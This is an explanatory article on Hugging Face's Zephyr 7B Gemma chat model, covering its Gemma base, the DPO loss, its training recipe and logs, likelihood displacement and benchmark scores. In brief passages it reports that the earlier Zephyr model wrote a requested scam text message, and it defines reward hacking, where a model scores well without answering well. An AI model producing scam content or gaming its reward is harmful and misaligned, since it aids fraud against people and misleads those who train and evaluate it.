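# Zephyr 7B Gemma: Hugging Face's open preference-tuning recipe applied to Google's Gemma 7B

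## What the model is and the method it inherited

Zephyr 7B Gemma is a chat model, mainly for English, with freely downloadable weights. Hugging Face, a company that runs a public site for sharing machine-learning models and datasets, released it on 1 March 2024. *Model Card for Zephyr 7B Gemma* names Lewis Tunstall and Philipp Schmid as the model's creators. They started from Gemma 7B, a language model Google had published nine days earlier, and trained it further to act as an assistant. It was the third Zephyr model from Hugging Face's H4 team (short for "Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy"), which had made the first two from Mistral 7B, a model by the French company Mistral AI. The team published the data, code and settings along with the weights.

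The model has about 8.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, although the "7B" in its name suggests seven billion. *Gemma* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) lists 7,751,248,896 parameters in the body of the network and another 786,825,216 in the embedding table, which holds a vector of 3,072 numbers for each of 256,128 vocabulary entries. In *Google ships it*, Nathan Lambert (2024), a co-author of the first Zephyr paper, complained about the label, writing that Google "wanted to ride the comparison wave" of 7B models.

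The licence changed with the base model. The model card for Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta*, the second model in the series, lists the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* defines a modified Gemma as a "Model Derivative" and requires anyone who distributes one to include Google's use restrictions in their own terms, provide a copy of the agreement and mark the files they changed. The 2024 text also required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of Gemma. Lambert objected to that clause at launch, and Google has since dropped it.

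In *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024), Google uses the term "open models", not "open source", for models whose weights are free to access but whose use and redistribution are subject to separate terms. Google adopted a standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0, only with *Gemma 4* (2026). Zephyr 7B Gemma remains under the older terms.

### From base model to assistant

A base model is trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, because both are plausible text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes an answer more likely by training the model to give high probability to the assistant's replies in example conversations. Developers wrap each speaker's turn in fixed markers, called the chat template, and the model learns from these where a user's message stops and where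 its own answer should end.

SFT only trains a model to imitate example answers. It doesn't show which of two passable answers is better or what to avoid, so developers also use preference pairs, which consist of one prompt with a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" one. Companies such as Meta paid people to make these judgements, often at great cost. With AI feedback, another language model makes them instead. For the Zephyr models, both kinds of training data came from stronger models. ChatGPT wrote the conversations used for SFT, and most of the preferences came from GPT-4.

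The standard way to train on preferences was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first trained a separate reward model to predict the preferences, then had the chat model generate answers and adjusted it towards answers the reward model scored highly. This required holding several large models in memory and sampling text throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced a method that needs neither the reward model nor the sampling.

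### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) begins with the same goal as RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without drifting far from the SFT model. For any reward function r, this problem has a known exact solution: take the SFT model's probability for each answer, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round and solved for the reward:

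$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it sums over every possible answer to the prompt. But the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for the chance that a judge prefers one item to another, depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers share a prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that needs only the probabilities two language models give to two known answers:

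$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma\left(r_w-r_l\right)$$

The two rewards in it are

$$r_w=\beta\left[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\right]$$

$$r_l=\beta\left[\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\right]$$

- x is the prompt, y_w the chosen answer ("w" for win) and y_l the rejected one ("l" for lose).
- N is the number of preference pairs, so the loss is an average over all of them.
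- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, gives to answer y after prompt x.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model.
- β (beta) turns changes in log-probability into rewards. A lower value lets the model move further from the reference.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Logarithms are natural.

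r_w and r_l are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. Each is β times the change in that answer's log-probability since SFT. The margin is r_w minus r_l.

In a training step on one pair, the frozen reference model and the model in training each score both answers, which yields four log-probabilities. The training program puts these into the loss formula, calculates how the loss would change with each weight, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. On the first step the two models are identical, so both rewards and the margin between them are zero, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693.

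Zephyr 7B Beta was trained with a beta of 0.1. According to its training log, the average log-probability of the chosen answers in the evaluation set fell from about −254.2 to −299.5 by the end of training, giving a reward of −4.52. The average for the rejected answers fell further, from about −257.0 to −340.2, giving a reward of −8.32. The margin was therefore 3.80, and a pair with exactly that margin has a loss of only 0.022.

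Both rewards are negative, which means the model had become less likely to produce either the chosen or the rejected answers. The loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Rafailov and colleagues describe each update as raising the chosen answer's likelihood and lowering the rejected one's. That is the right direction for an update on a single pair, but it evidently does not describe the combined effect of thousands of updates.

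Training weights each pair by σ(rejected reward − chosen reward), so a pair that the model already orders correctly by 3.80 gets a weight of 0.022, and one that it orders incorrectly by the same amount gets 0.978. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

### The October 2023 recipe

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) applied this method to Mistral 7B without collecting human annotations. For SFT they used UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues that GPT-3.5 Turbo had generated. A model trained on all of it got capital letters wrong and opened its answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalisation, filtered out the unhelpful replies and kept about 200,000 dialogues.

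The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from different language models. GPT-4 had rated every answer on criteria such as honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following. The team used the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, because always taking the worst would have made the pairs too easy and too similar. Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 Nvidia A100 GPUs.

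To find out which steps mattered, the team trained Mistral 7B in four ways, with one pass over the data at each stage. They scored the resulting models on MT-Bench, a test of 80 two-turn conversations in which GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 10, and on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (win %) |
|---|---|---|
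| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.76 |
| SFT alone | 6.64 | 85.65 |
| SFT, then more SFT on the top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.54 |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.07 |

Sample output from the model trained without SFT, which scored 4.76, suggests that it had not learned the chat template. Asked what position a runner holds after overtaking the second person in a race, it gave the same first sentences as the full model, then kept printing empty speaker markers. This is a narrower problem than the failure to learn anything that Tunstall and colleagues describe. DPO compares finished answers and is a poor way to teach a model when to stop.

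The comparison between the last two rows is more informative. Both models were trained on the same UltraFeedback prompts and top-rated answers, but only the DPO model was also trained on rejected answers. Further training to imitate the top-rated answers lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.64 to 6.19, while DPO raised it to 7.00, so the benefit did not come simply from training on better text. The size of the benefit is less clear. The team reports "a large increase in both benchmarks", but the AlpacaEval gain over SFT alone is 0.42 points, with an uncertainty of about 1.2 points on each figure, and the MT-Bench gain of 0.36 has no error bars.

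The final model, Zephyr 7B Beta, had one pass of SFT and three of DPO and scored 7.34 on MT-Bench. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which is ten times the size and was trained on a lot of human feedback, scored 6.86, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 7.94. The extra DPO passes helped even though the model had clearly overfitted. After the first pass, it ranked all its training pairs correctly. Its loss on the evaluation pairs reached a low of 0.496 about a fifth of the way through that pass but ended at 0.750, worse than the 0.693 of a model that has not begun DPO.

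One reservation about these results is that GPT-4 both rated the training answers and marked the tests. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favour long answers and models that learned from it. A second reservation is that the recipe aims only for helpfulness and includes no safety training. When the team asked the finished model for a scam text message, it wrote one with a disclaimer underneath. Hugging Face also found that removing the built-in refusals and caveats from the datasets raised the MT-Bench score. Zephyr 7B Gemma had no safety training at the preference stage either.

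In November 2023 the team published the training code in *The Alignment Handbook*, a public Hugging Face repository. It has general scripts for SFT, DPO and evaluation, and a configuration file for each training run. The file lists every setting, from the dataset to the learning rate. A user can repeat a run by installing the stated software versions and starting the script with that file, or edit the file to try another base model or dataset. The project's news log, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *alignment-handbook* page, lists the Gemma recipe under 1 March 2024 and further recipes until July 2025.

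### Gemma 7B as the next base

Both earlier Zephyr models were built on Mistral 7B, so it was unclear how much of their success came from the recipe and how much from an unusually good base model. Gemma 7B offered a fair comparison because it was similar in size and at least as strong. For the Gemma report, Hugging Face ran both base models through the same six academic tests, and Gemma averaged 63.8 to Mistral's 61.0. About three quarters of that gap comes from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, where Gemma scored 50.9 and Mistral 37.8. On each of the other five tests, the two models scored within three points of each other.

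The Gemma Team trained the model on six trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, mathematics and code, with more of the high-quality material towards the end. It is a transformer, the standard design for language models, with 28 layers and room for 8,192 tokens of context. Some of its design choices are unusual. Its vocabulary of 256,000 entries comes from Gemini, Google's larger multilingual model, although Gemma is for English. Each of its 16 attention heads, which relate each token to earlier ones, is 256 numbers wide. FlashAttention, a widely used program for speeding up attention, could not handle that width on consumer graphics cards until its developer updated it on launch day. Lambert warned that such choices could make Gemma harder to fine-tune.

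Google's *Gemma* announcement introduced each size as both a base model and an instruction-tuned assistant. To make the assistants, the Gemma Team used SFT on a mixture of human and synthetic English conversations, then RLHF. Human raters compared pairs of answers, a reward model was trained on their choices using the same Bradley-Terry formula as DPO, and reinforcement learning then trained the assistant to score higher on that reward model. The team used a larger language model as a judge to help choose data and settings and to guard against reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without answering well. Google released the resulting weights but not the conversations or preference pairs, so outsiders could use the assistant but not rebuild it.

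They could start again from the base model, and many tried. Schmid (2024) wrote in *How to fine-tune Google Gemma with ChatML and Hugging Face TRL* that after a week Gemma seemed "not very friendly to fine-tune" with ChatML, the chat template that much of the open-source community used. The Kaitchup, a newsletter on language-model training, noted that many people had reported difficulties, and partly blamed bugs in the version of Gemma on Hugging Face's site. Tunstall and Schmid built a recipe to help people get started because the community had "struggled to do a good preference-tune of Gemma", according to *Introducing: Zephyr Gemma!*, a post on the same site announcing the new model.

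## How to train it: template, supervised fine-tuning and DPO

Zephyr 7B Gemma is trained in the same two stages as the October 2023 version, SFT and then DPO, but with far less data in each. Gemma needs a chat template before either stage can start.

| | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Gemma 7B | The SFT model |
| Training data | DEITA 10K: 9,500 conversations | dpo-mix-7k: about 6,750 preference pairs |
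| Passes over the data (epochs) | 3 | 2 |
| Batch size | 128 sequences | 128 pairs |
| Weight updates | 897 | About 105 |
| Time on eight H100 GPUs | 86 minutes | About 19 minutes |

### Fitting ChatML to Gemma

ChatML places one marker before each speaker's turn and another after it. Most base models have no tokens for these markers, so developers must add two entries to the vocabulary and two untrained vectors to the embedding table. But Gemma's vocabulary already contains two tokens, numbers 106 and 107, for the start and end of a turn in Google's chat format. In *ChatML Tokenizer for Gemma*, which he posted as philschmid, Schmid changed the text of those tokens to the ChatML markers without changing the embedding table.

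The result is not quite standard ChatML, because every input to Gemma must begin with a special beginning-of-sequence token. Schmid wrote in *How to fine-tune Google Gemma with ChatML and Hugging Face TRL* that he did not know why. Daniel and Michael Han (2024) found in *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* that training loss was higher without the token. In their test with a knock-knock joke, Gemma answered "Gemma who?" with the token and "Knock knock" without it. Schmid's template already includes the token, so his training code turns off the automatic insertion of special tokens to avoid adding it twice.

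ChatML also has a place for a system message, which holds a developer's instructions for the whole conversation. Zephyr 7B Gemma never learned to follow one, so any instruction about tone or format has to go in the user's turn. The sample code on the model card for Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-gemma* leaves the system message empty and includes a comment giving this reason. The code also sets generation to stop at ChatML's end-of-turn marker. If the model runs on past its answer, that setting is the first thing to check.

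### The software faults of March 2024

The Han brothers, who develop the fine-tuning tool Unsloth, published their list of eight Gemma problems on 6 March 2024, five days after the release of Zephyr 7B Gemma. Two of the problems affected Hugging Face's Transformers library, which the H4 team used for training.

One fault concerned rotary embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating vectors inside the attention layers. The software calculated the rotation angle from the position in bfloat16, a number format too coarse to distinguish large neighbouring numbers. In Keras, another machine-learning library with a similar fault, positions 8190 and 8191 both became 8192. The other fault concerned GELU, a smooth function that each layer applies to its intermediate values. Gemma uses an approximation of GELU, but Transformers calculated the exact function.

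The model card lists Transformers 4.39.0.dev0, a development version. It probably included the rotary fix, which was in release 4.38.2, although the label does not identify the exact commit. The GELU fix was still awaiting approval on 6 March, so the team trained with the wrong GELU variant unless it patched its own copy.

That need not have harmed the model. The two versions of GELU never differ by more than 0.0005, and fine-tuning lets the weights adapt to whichever is used. An outside repeat of the DPO stage with release 4.38.2, *zephyr-7b-gemma-dpo*, also provides some evidence that the rotary fault did little harm at that stage. Its final validation loss was 0.462, against 0.470 for the official run. Both runs started from the same SFT model, so the comparison cannot rule out an effect on SFT.

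### Supervised fine-tuning on DEITA 10K

DEITA is a method for choosing a small set of training conversations from a large one. In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (2023), Liu, Zeng and colleagues pooled about 300,000 examples from existing datasets and looked for those with demanding prompts, good answers and little overlap.

To measure difficulty, the researchers took 2,000 prompts and had ChatGPT rewrite each one five times, adding constraints or reasoning steps. ChatGPT then ranked and scored all six versions together, because it tended to give similar scores to examples it saw separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these scores to rate the rest of the pool, instead of using ChatGPT for all of it. They built a second scorer for answer quality in the same way. Finally, they kept an example only if its embedding, a vector that represents its content, was far enough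 from those of the examples already kept.

In tests with 6,000 examples and a 13-billion-parameter base model, random selection gave an MT-Bench score of 5.84, selection by difficulty 6.27 and selection by quality 6.19. With the full method on Mistral 7B, SFT on 6,000 examples scored 7.22, and DPO on 10,000 pairs raised that to 7.55. That beat Zephyr 7B Beta's 7.34 with far less data, which is probably why the H4 team tried the smaller dataset.

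DEITA 10K contains more text than its name suggests. A results file from the official run, which survives in bartowski's *zephyr-7b-gemma-sft-v0.1-exl2*, records 22.2 sequences per second over 5,184 seconds. That makes about 115,000 sequences, or roughly four per conversation on each pass, probably because the training program packed the data by joining conversations end to end and cutting them into pieces of equal length. Liu and colleagues add up the scores of all the turns in a dialogue, which favours long dialogues.

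Hugging Face recorded the loss after each pass:

| Pass | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9482 | 0.9848 |
| 2 | 0.8139 | 0.9610 |
| 3 | 0.7220 | 0.9732 |

The loss is the average negative log-probability of each correct token, so lower is better. In the third pass it kept falling on the training conversations but rose on the 500 held-out ones, which is the usual sign of overfitting. The rise was small, equivalent to a drop of about 1.2% in the typical probability of a correct token. The team still used the model from the end of the third pass rather than the one with the lowest validation loss.

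Three epochs of SFT looks risky, because Tunstall and colleagues found in the first Zephyr paper that longer DPO training made the model worse after more than one epoch of SFT. But their epochs were much larger. One pass over their dataset covered about 200,000 conversations, while three passes over DEITA 10K cover 28,500, counting repeats. The warning may still apply, since repetition causes memorisation, but the number of epochs alone isn't enough to tell. Someone repeating the recipe could test this by saving the model after each epoch and running DPO from all three checkpoints.

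### DPO on dpo-mix-7k

The preference pairs came from dpo-mix-7k, a dataset from Argilla, which makes tools for building datasets. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a mixture of multi-turn conversations, instruction-following tasks and UltraFeedback, the dataset behind Zephyr 7B Beta. Argilla kept only pairs whose chosen answer had a high rating. This filter raises the quality of the chosen answers, but some rejected answers may be nearly as good.

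Each of the eight GPUs processed two pairs at a time and accumulated results over eight rounds before each weight update, giving the batch size of 128. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose to 5 × 10⁻⁷ over the first tenth of training and then declined along a cosine curve. This peak is the same as for Zephyr 7B Beta and a fortieth of the rate used for that model's SFT. DPO needs small steps because it adjusts a model that already works. The main difference from the earlier recipe is that training took only about 105 updates, compared with roughly 6,000 for Zephyr 7B Beta.

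The model card does not list beta. Lu and colleagues, who built their experiments on this recipe, used 0.05, and the official log confirms that value. Between step 100 and the end of training, the average reward of the chosen answers went from −3.4575 to −3.3746, and their average log-probability from −431.5707 to −429.9115. The reference model's contribution cancels in the subtraction, so beta is the change in reward divided by the change in log-probability:

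$$\beta=\frac{-3.3746-(-3.4575)}{-429.9115-(-431.5707)}=\frac{0.0829}{1.6592}\approx 0.05$$

Sources give beta for the Mistral recipe as either 0.1 or 0.01, and both are correct, but for different runs. The released Zephyr 7B Beta was trained with three epochs of DPO at 0.1. Afterwards, Argilla found a few thousand wrong preference labels in UltraFeedback, and a bug was found that had ended SFT early. According to *Instructions to Replicate Zephyr-7b-β*, a page in the Alignment Handbook, the team then searched for better settings and found that one epoch at 0.01 performed about as well.

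The team also tried several values of beta for Gemma. Tunstall uploaded *gemma-7b-dpo-full-mix1-beta-0.05* and *gemma-7b-dpo-full-mix1-beta-0.1* on 29 February 2024, the day before the release. Another of his trials, *gemma-7b-dpo-full-mix1-beta-0.6*, shows the effect of a much higher value. The chosen answers lost only about 7 nats of log-probability (a nat is one unit on the natural-log scale), so the model stayed close to its reference. It ordered 72% of pairs correctly, the same share as the official run, but its validation loss was 1.77, far above the 0.693 of a model before DPO training. The loss was high because a high beta magnifies mistakes. If the model favours the wrong answer by 5 nats, the loss on that pair is 0.83 at a beta of 0.05 and 3.05 at 0.6. Validation losses from runs with different betas are therefore not comparable.

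Tunstall also varied the number of epochs. Validation loss was 0.490 in the two-epoch run, *gemma-7b-dpo-full-mix1-beta-0.05-epoch-2*, and 0.492 in a three-epoch run, but the log-probability of the chosen answers fell by about 41 nats with two epochs and about 70 with three. The third epoch moved the model much further from its starting point with no gain on held-out pairs, which is a good reason to stop at two.

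### Reading the official log

The table below shows the evaluation figures at the end of the official run. The second and fourth rows are calculated from the logged values with a beta of 0.05.

| Average per answer | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | −3.3746 | −4.9715 |
| Change in log-probability (nats) | −67.5 | −99.4 |
| Log-probability after DPO | −429.9 | −459.5 |
| Log-probability before DPO | −362.4 | −360.1 |

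Before DPO, the rejected answers were on average slightly more likely than the chosen ones. Afterwards, the chosen answers were more likely by about 30 nats. The margin is −3.3746 − (−4.9715) = 1.597. It is positive because DPO lowered the probability of the rejected answers more than that of the chosen ones.

A fall of 67 nats divides an answer's probability by about 10²⁹. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, so in a 400-token answer, each token became about 16% less likely on average. The chosen answers for Zephyr 7B Beta fell by only about 45 nats, even though its run was far longer. Its DPO beta was twice as high, so each nat of change counted for twice as much reward.

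The average loss of 0.4695 is well above the loss for a pair with exactly the average margin of 1.597, which is −log σ(1.597), or 0.18. The loss curve is steep for pairs in the wrong order and nearly flat for pairs the model already gets right, so a few badly misordered pairs can raise the average more than many correctly ordered pairs lower it. For example, if 72% of pairs had a margin of 2.71 and the other 28% had a margin of −1.25, the average margin would be 1.60 and the average loss 0.47, close to the logged values. The misordered pairs would account for nine tenths of that loss.

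These averages probably come from only 96 pairs, since every accuracy figure in the log is a multiple of 1/96. If so, the drop in accuracy from 75% at step 100 to 72% at the end is a difference of three pairs.

Training loss at step 100 was 0.19, compared with a validation loss of 0.47. The model was then near the end of its second pass, so it had already seen nearly every training pair and partly memorised them. This is overfitting, though milder than in Zephyr 7B Beta, which still improved on MT-Bench. Lu and colleagues also found only a weak link between evaluation statistics and MT-Bench scores. A rising validation loss is therefore a reason to test the model's answers, but it doesn't prove that they have got worse.

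### Why the chosen answers became less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it is the same if the chosen answer falls by 67 nats and the rejected one by 99 as it is if the chosen answer rises by 16 and the rejected one falls by 16. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the chosen answers' probability "likelihood displacement". They consider it benign if the lost probability goes to equally good answers and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

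In an experiment with a single prompt and one-word answers, researchers trained Gemma 2B, the smaller model in the same family, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44, and "yes" was among the words that became more likely. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors inside the model, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the other. Subtracting one vector from the other also removes much of what they share, including their negative meaning, and the direction that remains can favour a word with the opposite meaning.

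For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure this similarity with a score:

$$\text{CHES}=\langle S_w,S_l\rangle-\lVert S_w\rVert^2$$

S_w is the sum of the model's internal vectors at each token of the chosen answer, and S_l is the same sum for the rejected answer. The first term is large when S_w and S_l are long and point the same way, and the second subtracts the squared length of S_w. On UltraFeedback and another dataset, pairs with high scores contributed most to the fall.

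*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several proposed causes besides similarity, including the initial SFT model, limited model capacity and the "squeezing effect". *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains the squeezing effect. Once training has made the rejected answer very unlikely, pushing it down further also lowers the probability of most other answers, including the chosen one. That probability shifts to whatever was already most likely under the model.

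Some researchers think the fall is inevitable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that rests on this inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\le 0$$

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is never negative. Any change to the reference model therefore lowers the average log-probability of answers the reference model would itself have written. This doesn't have to hold for the answers in dpo-mix-7k, which come from other models. In *zephyr-2b-gemma-sft-dpo*, a run on Gemma 2B with the same preference data, the chosen answers became slightly more likely, ending with a reward of 0.22. But the margin was only 0.27, so the 2B model had learned much less from the pairs than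 the 7B model.

Once a chosen answer starts losing probability, more training is unlikely to reverse the decline. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three. Changing the loss or the data works better. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that adding an SFT term, which directly rewards the model for keeping the chosen answers likely, largely suppressed the decline. Razin and colleagues had more success removing the pairs with the highest similarity scores. The Zephyr recipe uses plain DPO and filters pairs only by rating.

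The official log doesn't show where the lost probability went. The danger is greatest when few answers are acceptable, as in mathematics, or when both answers in a pair are refusals. In one experiment by Razin and colleagues, training Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. An open-ended chat question has many good answers, so a model can move away from the exact wording of the chosen one with little loss of quality.

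### Time and cost

According to *Introducing*, training took 105 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, or 14 GPU-hours. SFT took 86 of those minutes, leaving about 19 for DPO. Lu and colleagues needed about 30 minutes for the DPO stage on eight older A100s. These times exclude trial runs. The earlier work by Google and the dataset builders, together with the use of OpenAI's models, cost far more than the final training.

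People without such hardware can train a small set of added weights on top of a compressed copy of Gemma, a technique called QLoRA. Schmid's tutorial does this with the same ChatML template on a single 24 GB graphics card. Three epochs of SFT on 15,000 examples took four and a quarter hours and cost about five dollars.

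## How it scored against the Mistral-based Zephyr

Zephyr 7B Gemma scored higher than Zephyr 7B Beta on MT-Bench, about the same on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and lower on every other test for which Hugging Face published scores.

### The tests and the official scores

MT-Bench has 80 conversations, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, reasoning, mathematics, coding, extracting facts from a text, science and the humanities. Each conversation has an opening question and a fixed follow-up. GPT-4 rates the answers to both, so the score is the mean of 160 ratings. LMSYS introduced the test in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) because the research group thought existing benchmarks might fall short for chatbots.

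IFEval has about 500 prompts with requirements that a program can check. One prompt asks for a summary of a Wikipedia page in at least 300 words, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. The program checks only those requirements, so a bad summary can pass. Testers can count results by prompt, where one missed requirement (here, even a single comma) fails the whole answer, or by requirement. Hugging Face published one figure per model and did not say which method it used.

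The remaining results come from four suites of multiple-choice questions. The test software counts the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its choice, rather than having the model write an answer.

- AGIEval takes its questions from real exams, according to Google's *Gemma Open Models*. The version used here has eight parts, most of them from the American SAT and the law-school admission test.
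- GPT4All combines seven older tests of common sense, elementary science and reading.
- TruthfulQA measures how much probability the model puts on true answers rather than on popular misconceptions.
- BigBench is a set of 18 puzzles, such as working out a date or keeping track of objects while people swap them.

| Test | Zephyr 7B Gemma | Zephyr 7B Beta | Gemma 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 7.81 | 7.34 | 6.38 |
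| IFEval (%) | 28.76 | 43.81 | 38.01 |
| AGIEval (%) | 34.22 | 37.52 | 21.33 |
| GPT4All (%) | 66.37 | 71.77 | 40.84 |
| TruthfulQA (%) | 52.19 | 55.26 | 41.70 |
| BigBench (%) | 37.10 | 39.77 | 30.25 |
| Average of the four suites | 47.47 | 51.08 | 33.53 |

The MT-Bench score is close to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 7.94, which is impressive for a model that took under two hours to train. But the lead over Beta is less certain than the deficits. Hugging Face gave no error bars for MT-Bench. Assuming a standard deviation of 2.5 points for each model's 160 ratings, the difference between the two means would have a standard error of 0.28, and the lead of 0.47 would be only 1.7 times that.

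Zephyr 7B Gemma trails by 15 points on IFEval. With 500 prompts, the standard error of such a difference is about 3 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be chance. The standard errors on the model card also imply that the 5.4-point deficit on GPT4All is real, while the 3.1-point deficit on TruthfulQA could be chance. A few BigBench puzzles were too hard to reveal much about either model. With five swapped objects, Zephyr 7B Gemma was right 20.08% of the time, about what guessing would give.

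### Why Google's assistant appears to fail

Gemma 7B Instruct's scores, in the right-hand column of the table, are suspicious. It scored 21.33 on AGIEval and 40.84 on GPT4All, while random guessing would score about 22.5 and 36, given the number of options in each test. It is hard to believe that a model with a respectable MT-Bench score would do little better than chance on elementary science questions.

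mlabonne, in *Gemmalpaca-7B*, published a table comparing another fine-tune of Gemma with Google's models, and its four suite scores for Gemma 7B Instruct are identical to those on Hugging Face's model card. Hugging Face therefore probably copied them instead of testing Google's model itself. The same table has a row for the untuned Gemma 7B, which averages 33.56 over the four suites and 38.49 on GPT4All. That second figure cannot be right. *Zamba* (2024), a paper on another 7B model, includes results for the untuned Gemma 7B on the same seven tests, and they average 71.2.

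The test software probably caused the low scores. A missing chat template could have hurt Google's assistant, but it could not explain the base model's very low score, because the base model has no template. A missing beginning-of-sequence token could explain both results, and Daniel and Michael Han had already shown that Gemma gives wrong answers without it.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains the free program that most people use for these tests. Its *Releases* lists "Add Gemma support (Add flag to control BOS token usage)" among the changes in version 0.4.2. BOS is the beginning-of-sequence token, and anyone testing Gemma with an earlier version could easily have left it out. A few months later, in *Gemma-2-9B-it scores*, staff of the Open LLM Leaderboard attributed that Gemma 2 model's low results "most likely" to the same missing token in their copy of the program.

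mlabonne does not state which version produced the table, so the missing token remains an inference. The conclusion that something went wrong is much safer, because the same base model cannot score both 38 and 71 on the same questions. The 14-point lead of Zephyr 7B Gemma over Google's assistant on the four suites should be ignored. The MT-Bench and IFEval scores come from written answers and show no such collapse, so they are more credible.

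### The Open LLM Leaderboard and the role of the base model

At the time, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard averaged six tests. They included TruthfulQA and three of the tests in or related to GPT4All: ARC (school science questions that simple search methods get wrong), HellaSwag (choosing the sensible ending to an everyday scene) and Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). The other two were MMLU, which covers knowledge of 57 subjects, and GSM8K, the school mathematics test, which is the only one of the six that requires the model to write out an answer.

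The matching row for Zephyr 7B Beta appears in *Overcoming linguistic barriers in code assistants* (2024), which reproduces the leaderboard as of 25 December 2023. The last column below is for *Gemma 7B Zephyr SFT*, a Weights & Biases model that applies the SFT stage of the older Zephyr recipe to Gemma 7B, without DPO.

| Test (%) | Zephyr 7B Gemma | Zephyr 7B Beta | Gemma 7B Zephyr SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
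| ARC | 58.45 | 62.03 | 61.43 |
| HellaSwag | 83.48 | 84.36 | 80.73 |
| MMLU | 60.68 | 61.07 | 60.33 |
| TruthfulQA | 52.07 | 57.45 | 43.35 |
| Winogrande | 74.19 | 77.74 | 74.19 |
| GSM8K | 45.56 | 29.04 | 49.8 |
| Average | 62.41 | 61.95 | 61.64 |

Zephyr 7B Gemma leads Beta by 0.46 points on average, entirely because of GSM8K. Over the other five tests Beta leads by 68.5 to 65.8. The overall lead is also tiny by the leaderboard's own standards: Beta has two entries in the December listing, and their averages differ by 0.36. (The card from Hugging Face for Zephyr 7B Beta still shows an average of 52.15. That comes from an older version of the leaderboard, with a seventh test and a GSM8K score of only 12.74, and should not be set beside 62.41.)

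The first two columns don't isolate the difference between Gemma and Mistral, because the H4 team also changed the SFT data, the preference pairs, DPO's beta parameter, the number of epochs and the chat template. A clean comparison would need two more models, Gemma trained with Zephyr Beta's full recipe and Mistral trained with the full new one. Without those, the best available evidence is a handful of partial comparisons, which support different conclusions depending on the test.

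The mathematics lead almost certainly comes from Gemma. The untuned Gemma was already 13 points ahead of Mistral on GSM8K, and the Weights & Biases model still scored 49.8 (calculated from its average and its other five scores) after SFT on the older data. Zephyr 7B Gemma scored slightly lower than the Weights & Biases model, so its new recipe doesn't seem to have added any mathematical ability.

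The deficit on GPT4All probably comes from the fine-tuning. In *Zamba*'s results, the untuned Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B both average 71.2 on the seven tests. After tuning, Beta scored 71.77, about the same as its base, while Zephyr 7B Gemma scored nearly five points below its own. The largest drop was on Winogrande, from 73.8 to 64.09. The base and tuned results come from different laboratories, so a difference in set-up could account for some of the drop. Hugging Face's evaluation may also have had a milder form of the fault that spoiled the scores of Google's assistant. But the leaderboard's ARC scores are also consistent with fine-tuning as the cause. Gemma scored 61.43 with the older SFT data, close to Beta, and 58.45 with the new recipe.

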